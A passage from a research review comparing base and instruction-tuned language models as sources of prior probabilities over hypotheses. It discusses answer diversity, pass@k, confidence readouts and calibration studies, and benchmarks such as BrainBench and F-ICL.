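Some tuned models instead give answers that are too varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured the probability that two independent answers to the same question agree, and divided it by the same figure for people. The model is too narrow if this ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. For example, if three theories have probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, two answers agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the probabilities are 0.923, 0.075 and 0.0025, two answers agree with probability of about 0.86, and the ratio of the second figure to the first is 2.3.

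Three of four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families were too narrow on three large opinion surveys, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth model's median ratio was close to 1. On programming problems, both Gemma models wrote programs more alike than people's, while both Qwen models wrote programs less alike than people's.

SFT on human answers corrected both too little and too much variety. Beyond roughly 3,000 survey examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1. But with too few examples, the one model that was already well matched first lost variety, reaching a ratio of 2.2, before recovering. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two agreement probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that fits the human answers closely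 enough must have about the right variety.

This is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning always narrows a model. However, the "base" models in the experiments were already instruction-tuned, so it doesn't compare pretrained models with tuned ones. The ratio is also a weak test of a prior. Swapping the probabilities of theories A and C leaves it unchanged, and a theory with probability 0.0025 adds only about six millionths to the agreement probability, so a model could stop producing that theory and still score 1.

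### Variety among good answers

Some of a base model's extra variety comes from mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only the correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so tuning had mostly removed variety among correct answers. The share that remained was 57 to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another, HumanEval, where nearly all the lost variety had come from wrong programs. Karouzos and colleagues also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) for the finding that preference-tuned models are more varied than others when only high-quality outputs are counted.

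The poems in West and Potts's study show the same tension. Human judges ranked the base model's poems first for originality in all four contests, but these poems had the lowest median rank for overall preference, 10.5 out of 15. The test is small, and the originality of a model's poems is a poor guide to whether its theories are plausible.

#### Many attempts at one problem

Mathematics provides a cleaner test of whether rare answers are worth having. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained for reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@128 is nearly 100%. If training makes it solve six of the problems every time and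 the other four never, pass@1 rises to 60% and pass@128 falls to 60%.

The real curves crossed in this way on all six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25.

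Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs had as much entropy as the base model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. The added randomness evidently didn't restore the solutions that training had suppressed. They also tried a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so a weak penalty didn't preserve the rare solutions either.

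Yue and colleagues' broader claim, that reasoning training creates no new reasoning ability, is less secure. It rests partly on an analysis of the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions, which covered only two problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum. The two claims are compatible because Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and leave open whether more training would change it.

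They also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces solved more problems than its base model at every k. OLMo 3 Think lost most of its variety through this kind of training. A tuned model can therefore give fewer different answers to each question and still reach some correct ones that its base model would miss.

#### Is the extra variety worth having?

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if a checker finds a correct answer among 128 attempts. Nobody has such a checker for an unsettled theory, so a base model's better coverage is useful only if something else can sort the candidates. Bayes' rule partly does this, because a false theory usually makes the data improbable and so loses probability as evidence comes in.

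Leaving out the true theory also does much more harm than including worthless ones. Adding ten worthless theories that share 10% of the prior lowers every other theory's prior by a tenth and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Leaving out the true theory sets its posterior to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Noise also increases the number of samples needed much less than collapse does. If half of a base model's answers were unusable and theory C's share fell from 0.20 to 0.10, the user would need 29 samples instead of 14 for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 1,197 after collapse.

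This favours a base model for finding candidates, as long as the evidence is strong enough to rule out the bad ones. A single weak experiment often can't do that. Among 200 sampled theories, several false ones may fit a small data set by chance, and someone still has to work out what each theory predicts.

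## Does the verdict depend on how the probability is extracted?

One checkpoint can give very different probabilities for the same candidate theories, depending on the readout. Suppose a user wants the prior odds between stress and a bacterium, and has a model continue the text "The main cause of stomach ulcers is". In this invented example, the model gives the single token "stress" a probability of 0.20. It gives the five tokens of "infection with a spiral bacterium" probabilities of 0.05, 0.50, 0.30, 0.04 and 0.50, whose product is 0.00015. String likelihood therefore favours stress by about 1,333 to 1.

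Much of that gap comes from how the answers are worded. The longer phrase loses probability with every extra word, and it is only one of many ways to name a bacterium. If the user instead samples 1,000 answers and counts every wording of each theory, they might find 300 that name stress and 60 that name a bacterium, which gives odds of 5 to 1 for stress. Researchers often correct string likelihood for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.20 and 0.17, which almost removes the difference. The last column of the table updates each result on an experiment that favours the bacterium by a factor of 10, assuming these are the only two theories.

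| Readout | Prior odds, stress to bacterium | Posterior probability of the bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| String likelihood | 1,333 to 1 | 0.7% |
| Sampled frequency | 5 to 1 | 67% |
| Geometric mean per token | 1.2 to 1 | 90% |

### What each readout measures and costs

String likelihood takes little compute, since one pass through the model scores a sentence of any length, and it works with any checkpoint whose token probabilities the user can see. But it measures how likely one exact wording is, rather than how likely the hypothesis is. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities doesn't fix this, because the resulting values don't add up to one over all possible answers. They therefore aren't probabilities, and the ratio of two of them isn't really odds. String likelihood is safest when the rival sentences have the same structure and differ by a word or two, as in the causal test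 of *LMPriors*, where two variables swap positions.

A theory's frequency among sampled answers includes all its wordings, but the user needs many samples and a rule for deciding which answers mean the same thing. The standard error of an estimated share p from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a theory with a true share of 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with 10 samples and 1.4 with 1,000. The user can sample from any checkpoint, including a closed one, though tuning may have removed the rarer theories from the samples.

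P(True) takes one forward pass per theory, and the theory's length matters much less because the readout scores only the word "True". However, the model has to treat the text as a question about truth. Base models can do this, but Kadavath and colleagues found that their P(True) stays near 50% unless the prompt contains examples.

Asking a model to state a percentage takes only one short reply and works on closed models, but the model has to follow instructions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five base models a prompt with a template for the reply but no worked examples. They could extract an answer and a probability from only 12% of the replies for Ministral 3 8B, 16% for Llama 3 8B and 37% for Mistral 7B, compared with 93% and 97% for two Qwen base models. Instruction-style text in Qwen's pretraining data may explain the difference, although the Qwen models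 were also the only ones prompted in a chat format.

### Asking a tuned model for its confidence

Many 2023 chat models did not return token probabilities, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether models would give well-calibrated probabilities when asked. They gave five tuned models 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA. For sampled frequency, they drew ten answers per question and used another language model to group equivalent answers. For stated confidence, they asked for either one guess or several, each with a probability, and kept the most probable guess. The table gives the ECE on SciQ.

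| Model | Sampled frequency | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Across the three data sets, stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampled frequency in 12 of 15 cases with one guess and in 14 with four. On TriviaQA, stated confidence with one guess cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.078 to 0.024. Calibration remained poor on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's ECE was 0.198 even with four guesses. P(True), which Tian and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5, did worse than sampled frequency on every data set.

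The benefit of several guesses resembles a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. This benefit is encouraging for anyone who wants a prior, since asking for a prior means asking for several rival theories and their probabilities.

But the improvement was mostly in the scale of the probabilities, which a user with an answer key could have corrected anyway. For the two GPT models on SciQ, the four-guess prompt ranked answers by their chance of being correct about as well as sampled frequency did. For the other three models, its ranking was clearly worse.

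The sampled frequencies were also crude. Ten samples can only give multiples of 10%, though doubling the number for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference. Tian and colleagues sampled the Claude models at their default top-p of 0.7. At that setting, if one first token held 70% of the probability, all ten samples would begin with it. This probably made Claude's sampled frequencies more overconfident than its underlying distribution. The study is therefore good evidence that asking a chat model for a probability works better than sampling a few answers, but it provides little evidence about exact token probabilities, which Tian and colleagues did not have for most of the models.

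### The same answers in a different context

Later studies disagreed about whether stated confidence or token probability is better. Kim and Kang found that the comparison depends heavily on the text before the answer. Across 20 combinations of five open tuned models and four question sets, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities in different contexts.

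| Context before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

When only the question preceded the answer, the mean score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models looked underconfident. They looked overconfident about the same answers when the score was computed with the full prompt, which put the mean above accuracy in all 20. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than the score's AUROC in one context and lower than in the other.

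Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and the request for a probability had almost no effect. A chat model probably tends to answer a plain question in a full sentence, so it assigns little probability to a bare word or phrase, however confident it is in the answer. He et al. found a similar formatting problem in base models.

Almost all of these studies measure a model's confidence in its own answer, but a prior often has to cover theories that someone else supplies. Kim and Kang also tested supplied answers, by inserting an answer and letting the model write only the probability. On average, a correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two got the same probability in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. If a true theory got 80% and its false rival 74%, the prior odds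 would be 1.08 to 1, barely different from treating the two as equally likely.

Wording affected stated confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, correct answers got 11.4 points more confidence when they used the data set's main spelling than when they used another accepted name. Plausible wrong answers got slightly more confidence than correct answers under the other name. Stated percentages are therefore sensitive to wording, as string likelihood is, even though the model reads the whole claim before it gives a number. A theory in a new vocabulary could get a low stated prior for the same reason that it gets a low string likelihood.

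### Do reasoning models state better probabilities?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models built from the same base. The models reasoned about the question and about their confidence, then picked one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.129 after instruction tuning and 0.042 after training on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, with almost the same accuracy. The instruction-tuned version put more than 80% of its answers in the top two ranges it used, around 85% and 95%.

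The count of 33 may be slightly off, because the tables give identical figures, to three decimals, for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which is probably a copying error. Yoon and colleagues also found that calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and that ordinary tuned models improved when the prompt contained examples of slow, self-correcting reasoning. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the written reasoning itself.

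*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result. The table covers three versions of Qwen2.5-32B: the instruction-tuned model, one trained on reasoning traces, and one with reinforcement learning added to that training. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and FreshQA, like SimpleQA, tests factual recall.

| Version | ECE on GPQA-Diamond | ECE on SimpleQA | ECE on FreshQA |
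|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.438 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.483 |
| Reasoning traces and reinforcement learning | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.442 |

Reasoning training improved calibration on science questions and, if anything, worsened it on factual ones. But the factual scores count only the questions a model attempted. The instruction-tuned version declined 2,492 questions, while the two reasoning versions declined 76 and 63, so their scores cover different sets of questions. The ECE also leaves out what declining indicates about a model's confidence.

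*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposing result from tests of four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. A second pass, in which a model looked for flaws in the reasoning from the first, improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

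These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Yoon and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are better calibrated than other tuned models, while Mei and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are well calibrated. A model can become much better calibrated and still be overconfident. Mei and colleagues also found that longer reasoning had the strongest effect on questions the model got wrong. Part of that effect could be selection, because longer reasoning changes which questions the model gets wrong, and the questions it still misses may be the ones with the most convincing wrong answers.

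Neither side provides much evidence that models' confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers on hard questions. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test, the reasoning models Yoon and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.59, where 0.50 is chance. Their Brier scores still improved, seemingly largely because the models were less confident overall. None of the three studies included a base model.

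Stated confidence may also do worse than token probabilities in reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that it does worse in models trained with reinforcement learning. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that token scores were better than stated scores at catching unsafe or hallucinated text when false alarms had to be rare, even though reasoning improved the stated scores.

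What a stated percentage measures also depends on when the model is asked for it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a percentage given before any reasoning estimates the probability that the model will solve the problem, while one given after the answer estimates the probability that the answer is right. To get a prior over theories, the prompt has to name the theory and ask about it directly, because neither of these estimates is such a prior.

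#### Averaging over the percentages

A model that writes "0.9" may have nearly written "0.6", and one can recover this from the token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a readout that takes the probability of each digit after "0." and averages the midpoints of the ten ranges:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model gives "9" a probability of 60% and "6" a probability of 40%, the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.83. This method requires a model that follows instructions and access to its token probabilities, so it suits open instruction-tuned models best.

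*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) used a similar average with GPT-4o. The system had a Brier score of 0.186 on 72 forecasts, against 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. It also retrieved news and applied a correction fitted to other forecasts, so the averaging may account for only a small part of the improvement.

### How working systems handle the prior

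Some systems apply Bayes' rule to hypotheses stated in words. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) models how people learn a concept such as "powers of two" from a few example numbers. The language model Codex proposes descriptions of the concept from the examples. The prior for each description is the probability that CodeGen, a much smaller model, assigns to its text. To compute the likelihood, Codex translates the description into a program that lists the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit. If n numbers fit, each example has a probability of about 1/n.

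This range contains 50 even numbers and seven powers of two, counting 1. The single example 16 therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 7 to 1, and the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 together favour it by about 2,600 to 1, so the prior matters mainly when 16 is the only example.

With 50 to 100 proposals, string likelihood gave a decent fit to the average ratings of eight people, but a prior that Ellis fitted to human ratings did better. (Ellis calls it a "tuned prior", but it is unrelated to instruction tuning.) Writing the hypotheses in Python instead of English made the fit much worse, even with a fitted prior, so the language of the hypotheses matters here, as it does for description length. The success of string likelihood is limited evidence for using it on scientific theories because the descriptions were short, Ellis also fitted a temperature to the posterior, and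 the test measured agreement with people, since the game has no correct answer.

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) avoids scoring the prior. The system keeps a population of worded hypotheses, has a language model suggest a revision of each, and decides whether to accept the revision. The standard method, Metropolis–Hastings, accepts a change from hypothesis θ to θ′ with probability

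min(1, [P(D | θ′) P(θ′) / (P(D | θ) P(θ))] × [q(θ | θ′) / q(θ′ | θ)])

where q is the probability of proposing one hypothesis from the other. Zhang, Lian and Li keep only the ratio of likelihoods, because they consider it intractable to compute the model's probability for a whole hypothesis.

This claim is too strong for an open model, which can score any one wording of a hypothesis in a single pass, as CodeGen did for Ellis. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of the same hypothesis is harder, and closed models may not return token probabilities at all. Dropping the prior from the formula doesn't remove its influence either. Hypotheses that the language model suggests often will tend to fill the population, so how often it suggests them acts as an implicit prior. The model is also shown a batch of data before it writes the first hypotheses, and errors on the data before each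 revision. The implicit prior therefore already reflects some of the evidence, which the likelihood then counts again.

*An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) directly compared ways of scoring hypotheses. Tuned models saw a few examples of a hidden rule, such as y = 5x + 3, and proposed five hypotheses about it. The researchers then picked the best hypothesis by the model's stated confidence, by the log probability of the examples given the hypothesis, or, for linear functions, by checking the formula. Stated confidence and log probability improved accuracy on the linear functions by similar amounts.

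This doesn't show that the two readouts would give similar priors. The log probability of the examples is a likelihood, and the stated confidence in the hypothesis given the examples is a posterior. Five points on a line also leave no real doubt about the right formula, and the task required only picking the best of five hypotheses, not estimating the odds between them.

### Comparisons of checkpoints and comparisons of readouts

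Most of the evidence that tuning causes overconfidence comes from comparisons that use the same readout for base and tuned models. OpenAI and He et al. used answer letters, and Nakkiran et al. used sampled answers. Tian et al. compared the token probabilities of the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B and found the chat version generally worse. Letters also seem fairly robust. When Kim and Kang switched to lettered options, changing the prompt moved the gap in ECE between stated and token confidence by less than 0.06 for four of their five models.

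The size of the damage is less certain, because it varied with the scoring method in Oh and Hwang's study. For short written answers, changing the prompt alone can reverse the direction of a tuned model's error.

The claim that tuned models recover good calibration when they output a percentage is different, because it is based on comparing two readouts of the same tuned model. Comparing that percentage with a base model's sampled frequencies changes both the checkpoint and the readout. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Kim and Kang report all four readouts for a base model and its tuned version. Kim and Kang come closest, with five such pairs. They found that changing the context shifted the same gap in ECE by an average of 0.140 in the base models and 0.287 in the tuned ones. But they had to discard most of the replies from three of the base models, and the remaining questions may not be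 typical.

Tuning distorts the distribution of a model's answers, but that doesn't make the base model a better source of priors for every method of extracting probabilities. A tuned model's stated percentages can be better calibrated than the frequencies of its sampled answers, at least for its own answers to factual questions. For theories that a scientist supplies, the model's weak ability to distinguish true answers from plausible false ones is a more serious problem than the choice between stated and token probabilities.

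## Which checkpoint does better when the hypotheses are scientific?

New experimental results can be used to test whether a model can tell true scientific claims from plausible false ones. Each experiment settles one small question, and a model whose training text ended before the experiment can't have read the result. A tester can check whether the model gives the real result a higher probability than an invented one.

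### Predicting neuroscience results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test, BrainBench, built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". The task is to pick the real abstract.

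The readout is a form of string likelihood. A model's perplexity on a text of t tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Since the two versions share nearly all their words, this is a case where string likelihood should work fairly well.

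The 15 models averaged 81.4% correct and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where chance is 50%. Neuroscientists who rated their expertise on an abstract in the top fifth still reached only 66.2%. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have used the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. Accuracy was no higher for papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as preprints, than for papers from later that year.

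Base models were more accurate than the chat and instruction-tuned versions of the same models (t(5) = 5.38, P = 0.002). The five degrees of freedom imply six pairs of models. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2 to 4 percentage points, or four to eight of the 200 abstracts. A single model's accuracy on 200 items has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the evidence comes from the consistency across pairs rather than from any one pair. Luo and colleagues suspect that training models for conversation hinders scientific inference.

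The difference matters little for a prior, because even a weak experiment would outweigh it. If a user knew only that a model picks the real result 82% of the time, the sensible odds on its choice would be 4.6 to 1, compared with 3.8 to 1 at 79%.

### What the BrainBench probabilities mean

Luo and colleagues took the absolute difference in perplexity between the two versions as the model's confidence, ranked the 200 pairs by it, and divided them into 20 groups. Accuracy rose with confidence in every model. They call the models "calibrated", but this is a form of discrimination rather than calibration in the strict sense, because a difference in perplexity isn't a probability.

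One can convert the difference in perplexity between two versions of an abstract into odds, but the raw odds may be far too extreme for a model that is wrong on nearly a fifth of the pairs. Suppose both versions have 300 tokens, and their perplexities are 10.0 and 10.1. The ratio of their probabilities is 1.01³⁰⁰, or about 20 to 1. If the second perplexity were 10.3, the odds would be about 7,000 to 1, because small differences per token compound over a whole abstract. A user would have to rescale the odds, and could use BrainBench's answer key to do this in neuroscience.

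Perplexity may also favour base models, because pretraining trains them to predict documents like abstracts. Luo and colleagues applied each model's instruction template "where appropriate", but chat models are rarely trained on abstracts in that format. A chat model could therefore predict abstracts less well without having lost any knowledge of neuroscience.

A follow-up experiment weakens the simplest form of this objection. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on two decades of neuroscience papers, and a second set on the same papers with every character in reverse order. The reversed models had higher perplexity on the BrainBench abstracts at all three sizes, yet they picked the real version at least as often. A worse overall fit to abstracts therefore needn't reduce accuracy, and the chat models probably didn't do worse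 merely because they assigned lower probabilities to abstracts in general. Tuning could still have distorted the relative probabilities of the two versions. Asking the chat models directly which version was real would have helped separate these explanations, but Luo and colleagues avoided prompting because earlier work had found it less reliable than probability scores.

The reversed models also raise doubts about how much scientific reasoning BrainBench requires. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them. Models this small are poor at reasoning in general, so BrainBench scores probably depend on a statistical sense of which results tend to follow which methods. That sense is useful for a prior, but chat models may score below base models because they have lost a little of it, not because their scientific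 judgement is worse.

Further training can also improve accuracy. Luo and colleagues continued to train the base model Mistral-7B on next-token prediction, using 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers and updating only a LoRA adapter. Its accuracy rose by 3 points, which is about the size of the loss from chat tuning.

### Outside neuroscience

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of base and chat versions in another science. The closest tests either measure something else or compare models that differ in more than the checkpoint.

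*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, has 405 tasks based on recent experiments in 33 sub-fields of physics, biology and chemistry. The models predicted about 20% of outcomes correctly, however confident they were. Human experts were right on about 5% of the outcomes they considered least predictable and about 80% of those they thought they could predict without running the experiment. The link between confidence and accuracy on BrainBench therefore doesn't hold on every test of scientific prediction. The difference could come from the sciences, the readout or the format of the questions, since choosing between two abstracts is much easier than predicting an outcome. The headline results compare models with people, not base models with tuned ones.

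*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compares checkpoints on recalling facts. A base model completing text scored 0.116 higher than its instruction-tuned version answering through a chat interface, and did better on every type of fact. Many facts that the base model could produce were very rare in the tuned model's output, much as tuning makes rare answers disappear from samples. But the interface changed along with the checkpoint, so we can't attribute the whole difference to tuning.

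In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, the instruction-tuned version did as well as the base version or better in every model family compared, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral. The benchmark tests how well models know the distributions found in real-world data, which is close to the knowledge needed to set a prior. But all the models did poorly, so the result mostly shows that neither kind of checkpoint is a good source of base rates.

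### A test with a known posterior

In real science, nobody can say what posterior a set of data justifies. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial world in which the hypotheses are short computer programs. The programs run on a machine called F, which has a tape of bits and five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, open a loop and close a loop. Ozelim and Zenil enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave them a description-length prior, like the one Bengio and colleagues favour for the Scientist AI.

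Given some examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs, the posterior probability that a new input produces output s is

P(s) = (weight of programs that fit the examples and output s) / (weight of all programs that fit the examples)

Suppose three programs fit, with weights 2⁻⁵, 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁷. The first outputs 01 and the other two output 10. Then 01 has a probability of two thirds, even though more programs output 10.

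The F-ICL benchmark compares this reference with a language model's token probabilities on two tasks. In induction, the model gets up to eight examples and predicts the output for a new input. In continuation, it gets part of an output and gives probabilities for 0, 1 or the end of the string. A score of 1 means the model matches the reference, and 0 is the worst possible score. Choosing 0, 1 or the end of the string with equal probability at each step scores exactly 0.5. This baseline already gives shorter outputs higher probability, as the reference does, with 1/27 for a two-bit string and only 1/729 for a five-bit string.

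Of the 46 models that returned token probabilities, 45 were further from the reference than the random typist, although some answered up to 92% of the queries correctly. The exception, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.51. Larger models gave more correct answers but were barely closer to the reference.

Two model families had base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same size. The table shows their scores and how many times each version changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing another example.

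| Model | Measure | Base | Instruct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | F-ICL score | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Ministral-3-14B | Correct answers lost | 9 | 39 | 54 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | F-ICL score | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Correct answers lost | 35 | 60 | 69 |

In both families, instruction tuning lowered the score by more than sampling error can explain, while accuracy stayed about as high. Reasoning training lowered the score further in one family and raised it slightly in the other. The comparison with the reasoning versions is less reliable because Ozelim and Zenil used matching settings to collect the base and instruct probabilities but sometimes used different settings for the reasoning versions.

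#### How far to trust the scores

Ozelim and Zenil stress that a low score doesn't mean a model is irrational. The prompt mentions only a fixed program and doesn't describe F, the prior, or the limit on program length. A model whose prior favors programs that resemble ordinary software could update perfectly and still end up far from the reference.

The reference predicts even the test's own strings poorly. On the continuation task, its log loss averaged 2.65 bits per token, compared with 1.59 for the random typist. This is because Ozelim and Zenil selected equal numbers of tasks at each output length and level of complexity, so the test contains more long and complicated strings than the prior would produce. A simplicity prior is optimal only when simple programs generate most of the data. The same applies to a Scientist AI with a description-length prior.

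A more specific weakness of the checkpoint comparison is that about 89% of the measured distance on the continuation task comes from the probability that the string ends. At the first position, where no string could end, the median model reached through an API gave "end" a probability of 44%. Chat models learn to mark the end of each reply, which may have raised this probability, though Ozelim and Zenil didn't check. Ranking the models by their probabilities for ending gives almost the same order as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.97), while ranking them by their probabilities for 0 and 1 gives a very different order (0.18). Much of the drop from base to instruct may therefore come from how the models predict the end of a string and have little to do with how well they infer which program produced it. When only 0 and 1 counted, most models were still further from the reference than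 the random typist, but by a smaller margin.

In a separate experiment, changing the chat template raised some models' scores by as much as 0.26, about twice the larger of the two drops from base to instruct, while their accuracy fell sharply. Ozelim and Zenil attribute most of this rise to errors in reading out the probabilities.

#### Losing a correct answer

The counts of lost answers don't depend on the reference prior, so they are better evidence that tuning changed how the models handle hypotheses. But a model can lose a correct answer without making a mistake. Suppose the true program has a probability of 0.2, a false program that gives the right answer has 0.4, and another false program that gives a wrong answer has 0.4. The right answer leads with a total of 0.6. If the next example rules out the first false program, the true program rises to one third, but the wrong answer now leads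 with two thirds. A model that updates correctly therefore loses the right answer until a later example rules out the second false program.

A Bayesian can therefore lose a right answer, but only while a false hypothesis has not been ruled out. The reference lost about one right answer for every nine it gained, and always recovered by the last example. The models together lost about one for every two gained, and nearly a quarter of the tasks that a model had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer. The counts in the table aren't divided by the number of answers each checkpoint gained, so part of the rise in losses could come from tuned versions solving more tasks along the way. Across all the models, though, the number of losses had almost no correlation with accuracy.

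This instability affects anyone who puts the evidence into the prompt and asks the model for an updated opinion. It matters less to someone who takes only the prior from the model and applies Bayes' rule separately.

### When the evidence is in the prompt

On familiar subjects, tuned models may ignore evidence. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, gave models labelled examples, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews or chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and asked for hypotheses about what distinguished the two groups. They measured how well each hypothesis sorted new cases. GPT-4o's best hypotheses were right 68.6% of the time on average over five tasks, whether the prompt contained 30 examples or none.

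Swapping the labels, so that fake reviews were labeled genuine, mostly changed accuracy by less than 3 points. Thirty examples should sway a reader who trusts the labels, though a sensible reader might instead conclude that the labels had been mixed up. The other two models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also did about as well without examples as with them. All three models were tuned, so the study can't show whether a base model would have relied more on the data.

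F-ICL found nearly the opposite on unfamiliar material. After a single example, 69 of 81 test runs had moved further from the reference because the models committed too strongly to that example. A model that barely responds to 30 examples on one subject and overreacts to one example on another can't be relied on to do the updating itself. In Liu, Yu and He's experiment, the data were more useful after the model had proposed its hypotheses. Ranking the hypotheses by their accuracy on held-out cases and asking the model to improve on the best of them raised the average to about 70%, with or without examples in the prompt. This supports using the model to propose hypotheses and a separate calculation to test them.

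### Priors over numbers

Statisticians often need a prior over a quantity, such as how much a person's risk of heart disease rises with age, and some have begun to ask chat models for one. The prior is usually a normal distribution, where the mean is the model's best estimate and the standard deviation expresses the uncertainty in that estimate.

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini (the abstract has "o4-mini") for priors on six predictors of heart disease and eight predictors of concrete strength. Each model was asked for one moderately informative set and one weakly informative set, with a confidence rating for each. The moderately informative priors had the right sign for every variable. For example, they were positive for cement, which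 makes concrete stronger, and negative for water, which makes it weaker.

The widths of the priors were less reliable. Riegler and colleagues used a KL divergence to compare each prior with the estimate from the data. This divergence becomes very large when a narrow prior gives almost no probability to the value that the data support. The table gives the divergence averaged over the variables, and lower values are better.

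| Model | Heart disease, moderate | Heart disease, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

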